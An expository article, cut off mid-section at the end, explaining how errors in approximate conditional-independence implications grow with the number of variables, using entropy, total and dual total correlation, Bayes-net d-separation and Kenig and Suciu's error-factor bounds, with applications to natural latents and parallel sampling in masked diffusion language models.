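# How the error in approximate conditional-independence implications grows with the number of variables

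## What does it mean for one approximate independence to follow from others?

Random quantities A and B are conditionally independent given C when someone who already knows C would learn nothing more about A by finding out B. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size and reading skill go together, mainly because both grow with age, but the link almost disappears among children of exactly the same age. The conditional independence statement is written (A;B|C), where each letter may stand for one variable or a group of them. Graphical models use such statements to describe a distribution over many variables with a graph, in which a missing edge stands for a conditional independence.

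Some sets of these statements imply others. If A and B are independent, and A and C are independent given B, then A and C are independent too. Researchers in artificial intelligence and database theory have studied such implications for decades, mostly assuming that the premises hold exactly, which they rarely do in data. As Kenig (2025) points out in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, algorithms that extract a graphical model from a sample find independences that hold only approximately, and the errors carry over to whatever one infers from them. Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, asked how wrong the conclusion can be when the premises are slightly wrong. The known answers range from an error no larger than the premises' errors combined, however many variables there are, to no guarantee at all.

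### Dependence in bits

A statement that nearly holds calls for a measure of how nearly. Kenig and Suciu take theirs from information theory, where the basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess, and its entropy is 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. It is zero exactly when Y determines X.

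Mutual information is the number of bits that two variables share:

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

Let A be the toss of a fair coin and B a report of the toss that is wrong one time in ten. A and B each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair has an entropy of 1.469 bits, so A and B share 0.531 bits of information.

Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that A and B still share for someone who knows C:

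I(A;B|C) = H(A,C) + H(B,C) − H(A,B,C) − H(C)

I(A;B|C) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the statement (A;B|C) holds, so it is a natural measure of the statement's error. Conditioning on C can raise or lower the mutual information between A and B, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* stress. If A and B are independent fair coin tosses and C records whether they match, then I(A;B) = 0. But anyone who knows C can work out B from A, and the formula gives I(A;B|C) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If A, B and C are instead three copies of a single toss, I(A;B) is 1 bit, but I(A;B|C) is zero because C determines both A and B.

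Most of the proofs in this subject come down to one identity, the chain rule, which splits the information in a group of variables into successive contributions:

I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

With the matching coins, the right-hand side is 0 + 1, because B alone gives no information about A, and C gives the whole bit once B is known. The same identity holds when every term is also conditioned on another variable D.

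The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P lies from a second distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence of P from Q is zero only when P and Q are the same. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, the divergence is 0.208 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.189 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite when Q gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under P. Mutual information is a special case. I(A;B) is the divergence of the joint distribution of A and B from the product of their separate distributions, which is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

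### Exact and approximate implication

An exact implication is a claim of the form "whenever all the premises have error zero, the conclusion has error zero". An approximate implication is an inequality:

error of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the premises' errors)

The error factor λ is the smallest number for which this holds in every distribution under consideration. An approximate implication with a finite λ always implies the exact one, because when the premises have no error, the conclusion has none either. Kenig and Suciu named the reverse direction the relaxation problem, which is to determine whether a given exact implication has a finite λ and how large it is.

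Requiring a finite λ is stronger than requiring the conclusion's error to vanish as the premises' errors do. Suppose that in some family of distributions the premises' errors sum to ε, which can be arbitrarily small, and the conclusion's error is √ε. The conclusion's error still goes to zero with ε, but it is 100 times ε when ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 times ε when ε = 0.00000001. Because this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, no fixed λ works for the whole family.

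The smallest interesting case is the one from the opening, which Kenig also uses as an example. The premises are (A;B) and (A;C|B), and the conclusion is (A;C). Two steps settle it:

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

The inequality holds because adding B to C cannot reduce the information they share with A. The equality is the chain rule. So the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors, and λ is at most 1.

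The factor is also no less than 1. Let B be a constant, A a coin toss and C the report that is wrong one time in ten. The premises then have errors of 0 and 0.531 bits, and the conclusion has an error of 0.531 bits. The bound is loose for some other distributions. By the chain rule with B and C in the other order, the conclusion's error equals the sum of the premises' errors minus I(A;B|C). In the extreme case of the matching coins, the premises have errors of 0 and 1 bit, but A and C are exactly independent.

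Both premises are needed. If A, B and C are copies of one fair coin toss, (A;C|B) holds exactly but (A;C) fails by one bit. If A and C are copies of one fair toss and B is an unrelated coin, (A;B) holds exactly but (A;C) again fails by one bit.

Longer derivations use a small stock of rules, which the literature calls the semigraphoid axioms. Each of them corresponds to a fact about conditional mutual information:

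- Symmetry: (A;B|C) and (B;A|C) are the same statement, with the same error.
- Decomposition: (A;BD|C) implies (A;B|C), because part of a group shares no more with A than the whole group does.
- Weak union: (A;BD|C) implies (A;B|CD), because by the chain rule the second error is one part of the first.
- Contraction: (A;B|C) and (A;D|BC) together imply (A;BD|C), and here the conclusion's error is exactly the sum of the other two.

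Each of these rules has an error factor of 1 on its own. The three-variable example is a contraction followed by a decomposition. A fifth rule, intersection, holds in distributions that give every combination of values a positive probability, but Kenig proves that it has no finite λ.

### Which statements, and which distributions

The size of λ depends on the form of the premises. A saturated statement mentions every variable in the system. With four variables, (A;B|CD) is saturated and (A;B|C) is not, but adding a fifth variable would make (A;B|CD) unsaturated too. A marginal statement, such as (A;B), has no conditioning variables. The same notation covers functional dependence, since I(B;B|A) equals H(B|A), which is zero exactly when A determines B. Kenig and Suciu came to the problem through databases, where the constraints that designers impose on tables translate into functional dependences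 and saturated statements.

The size of λ also depends on which objects the inequality has to cover. Entropy assigns a number to every set of variables, and these numbers obey two laws. Enlarging a set never lowers its entropy. And for any two sets S and T,

H(S ∪ T) + H(S ∩ T) ≤ H(S) + H(T)

The second law is equivalent to the statement that conditional mutual information is never negative. The Shannon inequalities are the two laws and everything that follows from them. A polymatroid is any function that assigns a number to each set of variables, assigns zero to the empty set, and satisfies these inequalities. It need not come from a real distribution.

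Some polymatroids are not the entropies of any distribution. For example, assigning ½ to each of three variables and 1 to every pair and to the triple satisfies all the Shannon inequalities. In a distribution with these entropies, any two of the variables would be independent and would together determine the third. If the values x, y and z can occur together, the probability of the triple would therefore equal p(x)p(y), p(x)p(z) and p(y)p(z), so p(x), p(y) and p(z) would be equal. Because the variables are pairwise independent, any two values of different variables can occur together, so all values of all three variables would be equally likely. Each variable's entropy would then be the base-2 logarithm of a whole number, which cannot be ½.

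Polymatroids are useful because a proof that uses only the Shannon inequalities holds for all of them, and there are finitely many Shannon inequalities for a given number of variables. However, Kenig and Suciu note that these inequalities do not suffice to prove every implication that holds for probability distributions. The value of λ therefore depends on the class it refers to. Going from distributions to all polymatroids can raise λ or make the implication fail, but it can never lower λ.

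### The error of a whole graph

So far each error has belonged to one statement about two groups of variables. Total correlation measures the dependence among many variables at once. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

Total correlation is also a KL divergence, from the joint distribution to the one with the same marginals in which all n variables are independent. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the sum of each variable's entropy given all the others. *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) credits total correlation to Watanabe and dual total correlation to Han. *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes* (2018) notes that the dual has no comparable expression as a divergence. The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Three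 copies of one fair coin toss have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit. Two independent fair coin tosses and a third variable recording whether they match have a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit and a dual total correlation of 2 bits.

Full independence is the simplest case of a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows never form a loop; the variables with arrows into Xᵢ are its parents. A distribution fits the graph when it equals the product, over all variables, of the probability of each variable given its parents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take the distribution as given and use the graph to state a property of it. The error of the graph is then the KL divergence between the distribution and its factorization along the graph:

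ε ≥ D( P(X₁,…,Xₙ) ‖ Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) )

For a graph with no arrows this divergence is the total correlation. For the chain A → B → C it is I(A;C|B).

The general case links this convention to Kenig's. Number the variables so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. Any distribution at all equals the product of the probabilities of each Xᵢ given all the earlier variables. The graph's factorization keeps only the parents among them. Dividing the first product by the second, taking logarithms and averaging gives one term for each variable:

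error of the graph = Σ I(Xᵢ ; earlier variables that are not parents of Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Each term is the error of one conditional independence statement. Kenig calls the list of these n statements, the first of which is trivial, the recursive basis of the network. A graph that holds to within ε therefore gives a set of premises whose errors sum to at most ε. For the two coins and their match record, a graph with no arrows has terms of 0, 0 and 1 bit, which sum to the total correlation of 1 bit.

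### Sum, average or cap

The definition of λ uses the sum of the premises' errors. Other authors report an average, or a cap, meaning a number ε that no single premise exceeds. With few premises the choice hardly matters. With a thousand it can change the apparent result by a factor of a thousand, as two invented cases show:

| Errors of 1,000 premises | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
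| 0.001 bits each | 1 bit | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
| One premise off by 1 bit, the rest exact | 1 bit | 0.001 bits | 1 bit |

An implication with a factor of 1 on the sum limits the conclusion's error to 1 bit in both rows. If we know only that each of n premises has an error below ε, the bound on the sum is nε, so the same theorem has a factor of n when stated in terms of ε. Kenig's result for Bayes nets is an example. Its factor on the sum is 1, but if each statement in the recursive basis of a network with n variables has an error of at most ε, the guarantee for a conclusion is about nε. Using the average error of the premises also requires multiplying by n, and the average doesn't show whether the error is spread across many premises or concentrated in one.

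The factor of n is sometimes real rather than a result of cautious bounding. Let A be a file of 1,000 fair random bits, and let Bᵢ be a copy of the i-th bit that is wrong 48% of the time. The premises are that A is independent of B₁, of B₂ given B₁, of B₃ given B₁ and B₂, and so on. The conclusion is that A is independent of all the copies together. Each premise has an error of about 0.00115 bits, and by the chain rule the conclusion's error is exactly the sum of these, about 1.15 bits. The error is therefore amplified by a factor of 1,000 relative to the cap on each premise's error, but not at all relative to their sum.

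People often cap each premise's error when they argue about one variable at a time. The blog post *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* states that if each of n dice shares at most ε bits of information with all the others together, then the dice are jointly independent to within nε. Two bounds can be safely compared only after the premises' error is expressed in the same way in both.

### Why very many variables matter

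Work on natural latents can involve large numbers of variables. A latent variable is one that appears in a model but not among the observations, such as the unknown bias of a die behind a series of rolls. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions which guarantee that one agent's latent is a function of another's when both agents make the same predictions. One intended case is a human mind and an artificial one. Their natural latents satisfy two conditions over observables X₁,…,Xₙ. Mediation means that the observables are independent given the latent. Redundancy, in their 2025 version, means that each observable alone is enough to determine the latent (each-one redundancy). An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, requires only that the latent can be recovered just as well after dropping any one observable (leave-one-out redundancy). The observables may be a thousand rolls of a die, the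 patches of a picture or the separate regions of a gas, so n can be very large. The mediation error is the KL divergence of one graph, which already adds up the contributions of all n observables, while the redundancy error is a cap on each observable separately. Wentworth and Lorell say that the bound they prove "scales with the number n of observables". If a bound grows in proportion to n, a cap of 0.01 bits on each of 1,000 observables allows an error of 10 bits, enough to cover the whole entropy of a latent with a thousand equally likely values.

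## How do many small dependencies add up?

The rule about n dice from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* is the simplest implication with arbitrarily many premises: variables that are each independent of all the others together are jointly independent. The post calls it the Joint Independence Rule and leaves the proof as an exercise. The chain rule supplies it in one line. The premises' errors are the numbers I(Xᵢ; the rest), where "the rest" means every variable except Xᵢ, and the conclusion's error is the total correlation:

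TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = Σ I(Xᵢ ; X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢ ; the rest)

The equality comes from applying the formula for a graph's error to the graph with no arrows. The inequality holds because Xᵢ shares at least as much information with all the other variables as with the earlier ones alone. The same argument works if we condition every term on another variable Y, so the rule also covers variables that are nearly independent given Y.

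The premises have to relate each variable to all the others at once, because independence of every pair is not enough. The two coins and their match record are independent in pairs but have a total correlation of 1 bit, so no finite λ exists when the premises cover only pairs.

### How much the rule overcounts

With two variables, the sum of the premises' errors is exactly twice the conclusion's error, because I(X₁;X₂) and I(X₂;X₁) are the same number. With more variables the overcount varies, but it always equals the dual total correlation. Writing each premise's error as H(Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ | the rest), and then subtracting and adding the joint entropy, gives

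Σ I(Xᵢ ; the rest) = [Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)] + [H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | the rest)] = TC + DTC

The chain rule also splits each premise I(Xᵢ; the rest) into the information that Xᵢ shares with the earlier variables and the information it shares with the later ones given the earlier ones. Summed over all i, the first parts equal the total correlation and the second parts equal the dual total correlation.

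*Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) interprets total correlation as the strength of the "collective constraints", the restrictions on combinations of values beyond those on each variable alone. It interprets dual total correlation as the "shared randomness", the part of the joint entropy that an observer could learn from more than one variable. A system can have strong collective constraints but little shared randomness, or the reverse.

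The imbalance has limits, which can be seen on a graph. In *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, Chen, Cong and Li (2025) define Zⱼ as the average information that one variable shares with j − 1 others, taken over all choices of the variable and the others. They call the sequence Z₁,…,Zₙ the information curve. The curve starts at zero, since a variable shares nothing with an empty set, and never falls, since a larger set shares at least as much. It ends at Zₙ, the average of the n premises' errors, so a rectangle of width n and height Zₙ has an area equal to the sum of those errors. The total correlation is the part of the rectangle under the curve, and the dual total correlation is the part above it.

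The first of the n columns lies entirely above the curve and the last entirely below it. Each of the two areas is therefore at least Zₙ and at most (n − 1)Zₙ, so neither can exceed the other by more than a factor of n − 1:

TC ≤ (n − 1) × DTC and DTC ≤ (n − 1) × TC

These comparisons follow from Han's inequalities, which *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces to a study of which many-variable versions of mutual information are never negative. They also determine the error factor of the joint independence rule. The total correlation is at most (1 − 1/n) times the sum of the premises' errors, and at least 1/n times that sum.

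When the error of each premise is capped, *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* shows that the total correlation, which measures the error in joint independence, is at least the largest single premise error and at most n − 1 times that error. The lower limit holds because the variables can be numbered so that the one with the largest premise error comes last, which makes that whole error one term of the total correlation.

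### Copies, parity and a chain

Three systems of 1,001 bits show how differently the same sum can divide:

| System of 1,001 bits | Error of each premise | Sum of the premises' errors | Total correlation | Dual total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one fair coin toss | 1 bit | 1,001 bits | 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| Random bits with an even number of ones | 1 bit | 1,001 bits | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
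| A chain in which each bit equals the previous one with probability 0.55 | 0.0144 bits (0.0072 at the two ends) | 14.4 bits | 7.2 bits | 7.2 bits |

Let X₁,…,Xₙ be n copies of one variable with entropy ε. Any other copy determines Xᵢ, so every premise has an error of exactly ε. The separate entropies sum to nε and the joint entropy is ε, so the total correlation is (n − 1)ε. This reaches the upper limit of 1 − 1/n times the sum of the premise errors, so for this rule too, any bound based only on a cap on each premise's error must grow in proportion to n. The entropy ε can be arbitrarily small. For example, if a thousand lamps share a circuit that fails on one day in a thousand, the state of each lamp has an entropy of only 0.0114 bits, but the total correlation of the lamps is 11.4 bits.

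The total correlation can grow with the number of variables even when the variables don't all depend on one another. If 1,000 variables form 500 separate pairs of copies, each premise still has an error of ε, and the total correlation is 500ε because the correlations of independent groups add.

In the parity example, n − 1 of the bits are fair coin tosses, and the last bit is chosen so that the number of ones is even. Any n − 1 of the bits are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Each premise therefore has an error of 1 bit, and the errors sum to n bits. The joint entropy is n − 1 bits, so the total correlation is n − (n − 1) = 1 bit, however large n is. The rule overestimates the conclusion's error by a factor of n, the most that Han's inequalities allow, because the single parity constraint produces all n premise errors and is counted once for each.

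Rosas and colleagues prove that, in systems of n ≥ 3 bits, total correlation minus dual total correlation is largest for copies of a fair coin, at n − 2 bits, and smallest for parity, at −(n − 2) bits. The only other distributions that reach these values are versions of these two with zeros and ones swapped in some positions.

Codes over larger alphabets cover the range between them. Chen and colleagues use Reed–Solomon codes, which list the values of a random polynomial of degree less than k at n points, using arithmetic with q possible values. Any k of the n symbols are independent and together determine all the others. The information curve is therefore zero up to position k and log₂ q after it. The total correlation is (n − k) log₂ q and the dual total correlation is k log₂ q, so the rule overestimates by a factor of n/(n − k). This factor is close to 1 when k = 1, 2 when k is half of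 n, and n when k = n − 1.

In the chain, the first bit is fair and each later bit equals the one before it with probability 0.55. Two neighbours then share 1 − H(0.55) ≈ 0.0072 bits of information, where H(0.55) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Given its predecessor, each bit is independent of all earlier bits, so the total correlation is the sum over the 1,000 neighbouring pairs, about 7.2 bits. The premises add up to about twice as much because each interior bit depends on both its neighbours, so the rule counts each link from both ends.

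The rule also gives a factor of exactly 2 when the dependences lie in separate pairs. Rosas and colleagues simulated systems of five two-valued variables with weak random interactions. When the interactions involved only pairs, total correlation and dual total correlation were almost equal. As they added interactions among three or more variables, dual total correlation grew larger than total correlation. So the rule works fairly well for weak dependences between pairs, but poorly for constraints that involve many variables at once.

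### Error per variable

The chain has a total correlation of 7.2 bits across its 1,001 binary variables, or about 0.0072 bits per variable. Whether one could reasonably call it nearly independent depends on whether one is asking about the average per variable or the total.

One question is how many of the variables would have to change to make the system independent. A theorem of Marton, which *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* restates in terms of total correlation, gives an upper limit. Changing some of the variables turns the actual distribution into the one with the same marginals in which all of them are independent, and the average fraction that has to change is at most

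√( TC / 2n )

with the total correlation in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). For the chain, 7.2 bits are 5.0 nats, and the limit is 5.0%.

A direct construction gives the same figure. Whenever a bit equals its predecessor in the original sequence, the construction flips it with probability 1/11. That reduces the probability of a match from 0.55 to 0.50, so each new bit is a fair coin toss whatever came before. On average, 50 of the 1,001 bits are flipped.

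The error per variable is the right measure when a mistake in one variable out of a thousand does about a thousandth of the harm of getting them all wrong. If changing one variable changes a score by at most 1/n, then treating the variables as independent changes the score's expected value by no more than the fraction above. Lengthening the chain does not make this bound worse, because total correlation grows roughly in proportion to n.

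The same measure can be small even when the dependence matters. Replacing the last bit of a parity system with a fresh coin toss makes all the bits independent, and the new bit differs from the original only half the time. On average, half a bit out of n has to change, and this fraction approaches zero as n grows. But if the last bit is there to detect storage errors, it is useful only because it depends on the other bits.

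Marton's limit also doesn't hold in reverse, so variables that are close to independent can still have a large total correlation. The lamps on the unreliable circuit differ from lamps that are always on, which are trivially independent, in one lamp per thousand on average, yet their total correlation is 11.4 bits. For variables with very many possible values, the paper constructs distributions that are just as close to independence in this sense but have a total correlation many times larger than n.

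### When the total matters

A total is the right measure when someone can pool evidence from all the variables, or when the whole configuration has to be right. The usual choice is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a fair coin decides which of the two distributions produces a sample, an observer who sees the sample can correctly identify the source with probability at most (1 + TV)/2.

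The best way to tell the chain from independent fair tosses is to count how many neighbouring bits match. The chain averages 550 matches out of 1,000 and independent tosses average 500, both with a standard deviation of about 16. The total variation distance is about 0.89, so an observer who counts the matches guesses the source correctly about 94% of the time. With 101 bits the distance would be 0.38, and with 10,001 bits it would be within a millionth of 1. The error per variable is practically the same at all three lengths.

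Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to divergence. In the form that Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker’s Bound*, states it,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 )

with the divergence in nats. When the divergence is a total correlation in bits, the right-hand side is 0.589 × √TC. A total correlation of 0.01 bits therefore guarantees a distance of at most 0.059. For parity, at 1 bit, the guarantee is 0.589 and the true distance is 0.5, since half of all strings have an odd number of ones and parity excludes them.

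But total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the inequality is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. For the chain, it gives a bound of 1.58. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), always gives a bound below 1, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that it is the tighter of the two above 1.594 nats, or 2.3 bits. For the chain, it gives 0.997, which is hardly more useful.

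A sharper inequality would not help much, because a large total in bits is compatible with almost any total variation distance from independence. For example, two files might both be blank with probability 0.999 and otherwise contain the same 10,000 random bits. They share 10 bits of information on average, more than the total correlation of the chain, but their distance from an independent pair is only 0.002 because they are almost never filled. A total of several bits can therefore come from a dependence that appears in nearly every sample or from a very large one that rarely appears.

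To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.05 through Pinsker's inequality, the total correlation must not exceed 0.0072 bits. With 1,000 variables, the joint independence rule then requires a cap of about 0.0000072 bits on each premise. With that many variables, a cap of 0.0072 bits on each premise guarantees nothing about total variation.

### Sampling many tokens at once

This total already matters in some language models. A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words), several at a time. Within one step it draws each new token separately, given the tokens already in place, and ignores any dependence among the new ones. Fewer steps mean faster generation, but the tokens have to make sense together, so a small error per token is not enough. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) splits the error of parallel sampling into total correlation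 and the inaccuracy of the model's predictions for single tokens.

If the model's single-token predictions are perfect and it fills in everything at once, the KL divergence of its output from the true distribution is exactly the total correlation. For the chain of 1,001 bits, this error is 7.2 bits. Drawing the bits in two steps removes nearly all of it. The model first draws every other bit, starting with the first. Bits two places apart match with probability 0.505, so ignoring the dependence among the bits in this step adds only about 0.036 bits of error in total. The model then draws the remaining bits, which are exactly independent given their neighbours. Copies and parity need only two steps for a perfect result. The model draws one copy and then the others, or n − 1 of the parity bits and then the last. Drawing all the copies in one step would give an error of up to 1,000 bits.

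Chen and colleagues calculate the average error for any sequence of step sizes when the positions are random. The error is the area between the information curve and a staircase drawn under it that stays level during each step. An earlier bound by Li and Cai grows with the sum of the terms I(Xᵢ; the rest), which is the sum of the premises' errors in the joint independence rule. Chen and colleagues show that the number of steps needs to grow only with the smaller of the total correlation and the dual total correlation, times about log n. This is a very large improvement for parity, where the sum is n bits and the smaller correlation is 1 bit. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) extends the dependence on dual total correlation to diffusion language models that corrupt text with random tokens or Gaussian noise instead of masks.

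However, choosing such a schedule requires an estimate of one of the two correlations, which may not be possible to get from the model's predictions. In a Reed–Solomon code, any set of fewer than k symbols looks completely random, so the dependence can't be detected until a query fixes enough of them. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling method can keep the error bounded for all distributions unless its number of queries grows in proportion to n. This is true even if the method only has to handle completely random strings and strings from an unknown code of this type.

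## For which kinds of statements is the error factor known?

The joint independence rule is a single implication with its own error factor. Kenig and Suciu looked for factors that cover every valid implication whose premises have a given form, and found them for saturated premises. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, found them for Bayes nets and marginal premises, and Kenig's later paper on graphical models lowered two of the bounds.

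In the table, n is the number of variables in the system, and the conclusion relates a group of k variables to a group of m others, with k no larger than m. Each factor multiplies the sum of the premises' errors.

| Premises | Conclusion | Upper limit on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive basis of a Bayes net | Any that follows | 1 |
| Saturated statements and functional dependences | A functional dependence | 1 |
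| Saturated statements and functional dependences | One variable and a group (k = 1) | 1 |
| Saturated statements and functional dependences | Two groups | First k × m (at most n²/4), later k (at most n/2) |
| Saturated statements, pairwise disjoint | A saturated statement | 1 |
| Marginal statements | One variable and a group (k = 1) | 1 |
| Marginal statements | Two groups | First k × m, later k |

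These limits hold for all polymatroids, and therefore for all distributions. No factor below 1 could cover a whole class, because the conclusion may be one of the premises. For premises of arbitrary form, Kenig and Suciu's bound for implications that follow from the Shannon inequalities is far weaker, at (2ⁿ)!. They also give an implication among four variables that holds exactly but has no finite factor.

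### Reading independences off a Bayes net

The recursive basis of a Bayes net contains one statement for each variable, but a graph usually implies many others. The standard way to find them is d-separation, a test that uses only the arrows. Take four yes-or-no variables: whether it rains (A), whether traffic is slow (B), whether a commuter oversleeps (C) and whether the commuter is late for work (D). The graph is

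A → B → D ← C

With the variables in alphabetical order, the recursive basis has two nontrivial statements: oversleeping is independent of rain and traffic, (C;AB), and lateness is independent of rain given traffic and oversleeping, (D;A|BC).

A trail is a path through the graph that may run along the arrows or against them. A variable on a trail is head-to-head if the arrows on both sides point into it, as D is on the trail from A to C. Two kinds of variable block a trail:

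- a variable that is not head-to-head, if it is in the conditioning set;
- a head-to-head variable, if neither it nor anything downstream of it is in the conditioning set.

A conditioning set d-separates two groups of variables when it blocks every trail between them. The recursive basis then implies that the two groups are independent given that set.

The only trail from A to C runs through B and D. When the conditioning set is empty, D blocks the trail, so (A;C) follows. Conditioning on D opens it, so (A;C|D) does not follow. For example, if a commuter is late and did not oversleep, rain becomes more likely. Conditioning on B as well blocks the trail again, so (A;C|BD) follows. The trail from A to D passes through B, so (A;D|B) also follows.

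Kenig proves that the error of any statement obtained by d-separation is at most the sum of the errors in the recursive basis. In the example, (A;CD|B) contains both of the conditional conclusions just mentioned, and the chain rule gives its bound:

I(A;CD|B) = I(A;C|B) + I(A;D|BC) ≤ I(AB;C) + I(A;D|BC)

To see the bound in numbers, suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that traffic is slow on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The commuter oversleeps on 30% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, whatever the traffic. On a dry day the chance of being late is 10% if the commuter gets up on time and traffic is normal, 50% with one of the two problems and 80% with both. Rain adds 10 percentage points in each case. The graph has no arrow from rain to oversleeping or from rain to lateness, so both premises are slightly wrong:

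| Statement | Role | Error |
|---|---|---|
| C is independent of A and B | Premise | 0.0097 bits |
| D is independent of A given B and C | Premise | 0.0040 bits |
| A is independent of C | Conclusion | 0.0097 bits |
| A is independent of D given B | Conclusion | 0.0060 bits |
| A is independent of C given B and D | Conclusion | 0.0015 bits |
| A is independent of C and D given B | Conclusion | 0.0075 bits |

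The premises' errors sum to 0.0137 bits, and every conclusion's error is below that. For the last conclusion, the bound is too high by 0.0062 bits, which is exactly the information that traffic and oversleeping share. That dependence increases the first premise's error but doesn't affect the error of a conclusion that conditions on traffic.

The proof removes the variables one at a time, starting with the last. The last variable, Xₙ, appears in only one premise. A conclusion that doesn't mention Xₙ follows from the other premises alone. If Xₙ is on one side of the conclusion, as in (AXₙ;B|C), let P stand for those of its parents that are in neither A nor C. Then

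I(AXₙ;B|C) ≤ I(APXₙ;B|C) = I(AP;B|C) + I(Xₙ;B|ACP)

The last premise bounds the final term, and the earlier premises bound I(AP;B|C). The parents can join A because they are d-separated from B given A and C. If they were not, an open trail from B to one of them could continue along the arrow into Xₙ. Kenig shows that when Xₙ is in the conditioning set, it can be moved to one of the two sides, giving a stronger conclusion of the form already covered. Each step uses a different premise, so the errors add without being multiplied.

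Some Bayes nets reach the bound, including the one for the earlier example of a file and 1,000 noisy copies of its bits. The premises in that example are the recursive basis of a graph in which the file has no arrows and every copy has arrows to all later copies. Kenig uses the same family of premises to show that the factor cannot be lower. Undirected graphs have no comparable guarantee, because the usual method of reading independences from them relies on the intersection rule, which has no finite λ.

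### Conclusions about two single variables

Saturated premises come in no particular order, and a derivation may need the same premise many times. Suppose that the pair x, y is independent of the pair u, v, and that x and y are independent given u and v. The premises are (xy;uv) and (x;y|uv), and they imply (x;y). Adding u and v to the conclusion one at a time gives

I(x;y) ≤ I(x;u) + I(x;y|u) ≤ I(x;u) + I(x;v|u) + I(x;y|uv)

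The last term is the error of the second premise. Each of the other two terms is at most I(xy;uv), the error of the first premise, so a careless count would use that error twice. With 1,000 variables in place of u and v, it would use it 1,000 times. But the chain rule splits the first premise in the same way as the conclusion:

I(xy;uv) = I(xy;u) + I(xy;v|u)

The first part bounds I(x;u) and the second bounds I(x;v|u). Together they add up to one premise, so the error factor is 1. In this small case one could also add u and v in a single step. Longer derivations use different premises at different steps, and splitting the premises keeps the total from growing.

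Kenig and Suciu turn this into a proof for any conclusion (x;y|Z) about two single variables. They first find a useful premise by using very simple distributions. Each is a table with two equally likely rows, which agree in some columns and differ in all the others. The columns where they agree are constants, and the rest are copies of one fair coin toss. In such a table, (A;B|C) has an error of 1 bit if C consists only of constants and neither A nor B does, and an error of zero otherwise.

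The proof is an induction on the number of variables outside the conditioning set Z:

1. Take the two-row table in which exactly the variables in Z are constant. The conclusion has an error of 1 bit there. Since the implication is valid, some premise (A;B|C) must also have an error of 1 bit. Its conditioning set C therefore lies within Z, and A and B each contain a variable outside Z.
2. The premise is saturated, so x and y are both somewhere in A or B. If they are on opposite sides, the conclusion follows from this one premise by decomposition and weak union, with a factor of 1.
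3. If they are on the same side, say A, pick a variable u in B that is outside Z. Then I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(x;u|Z) + I(x;y|uZ).
4. Let Z′ be the variables that Z and B have in common, and B′ the variables of B other than u and Z′. By the chain rule, I(A;B|C) = I(A;uZ′|C) + I(A;B′|CuZ′). The first part is at least I(x;u|Z). The second part is the error of a new saturated statement, which replaces the old premise.
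5. Repeat the argument for the remaining conclusion, (x;y|uZ), which has one variable fewer outside its conditioning set.

The process ends at the latest when x and y are the only variables outside the conditioning set. Step 1 then puts one of them on each side of the premise, and step 2 finishes the proof.

Step 5 is valid only if the reduced list of premises still implies the new conclusion. The original list implies it because the chosen premise makes x and y together independent of u given Z, and combining this with (x;y|Z) gives (x;y|uZ). The implication still holds after dropping the part used in step 4, because the new conclusion can fail only in two-row tables where u and all of Z are constant, and the dropped part has no error in those tables.

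Two-row tables are enough for this check because the induction assumes the implication only for them. This also gives a simple test of validity, because an implication among functional and multivalued dependencies that fails must fail in some table with two rows. Multivalued dependencies are the database counterpart of saturated statements. *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) also states this test.

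If the premises are saturated, a conclusion about two single variables has an error factor of 1, no matter how many variables the system has. The number of variables affects only the number of steps.

### From single variables to groups

The chain rule can break a conclusion about two groups into conclusions about single variables. For two groups of two,

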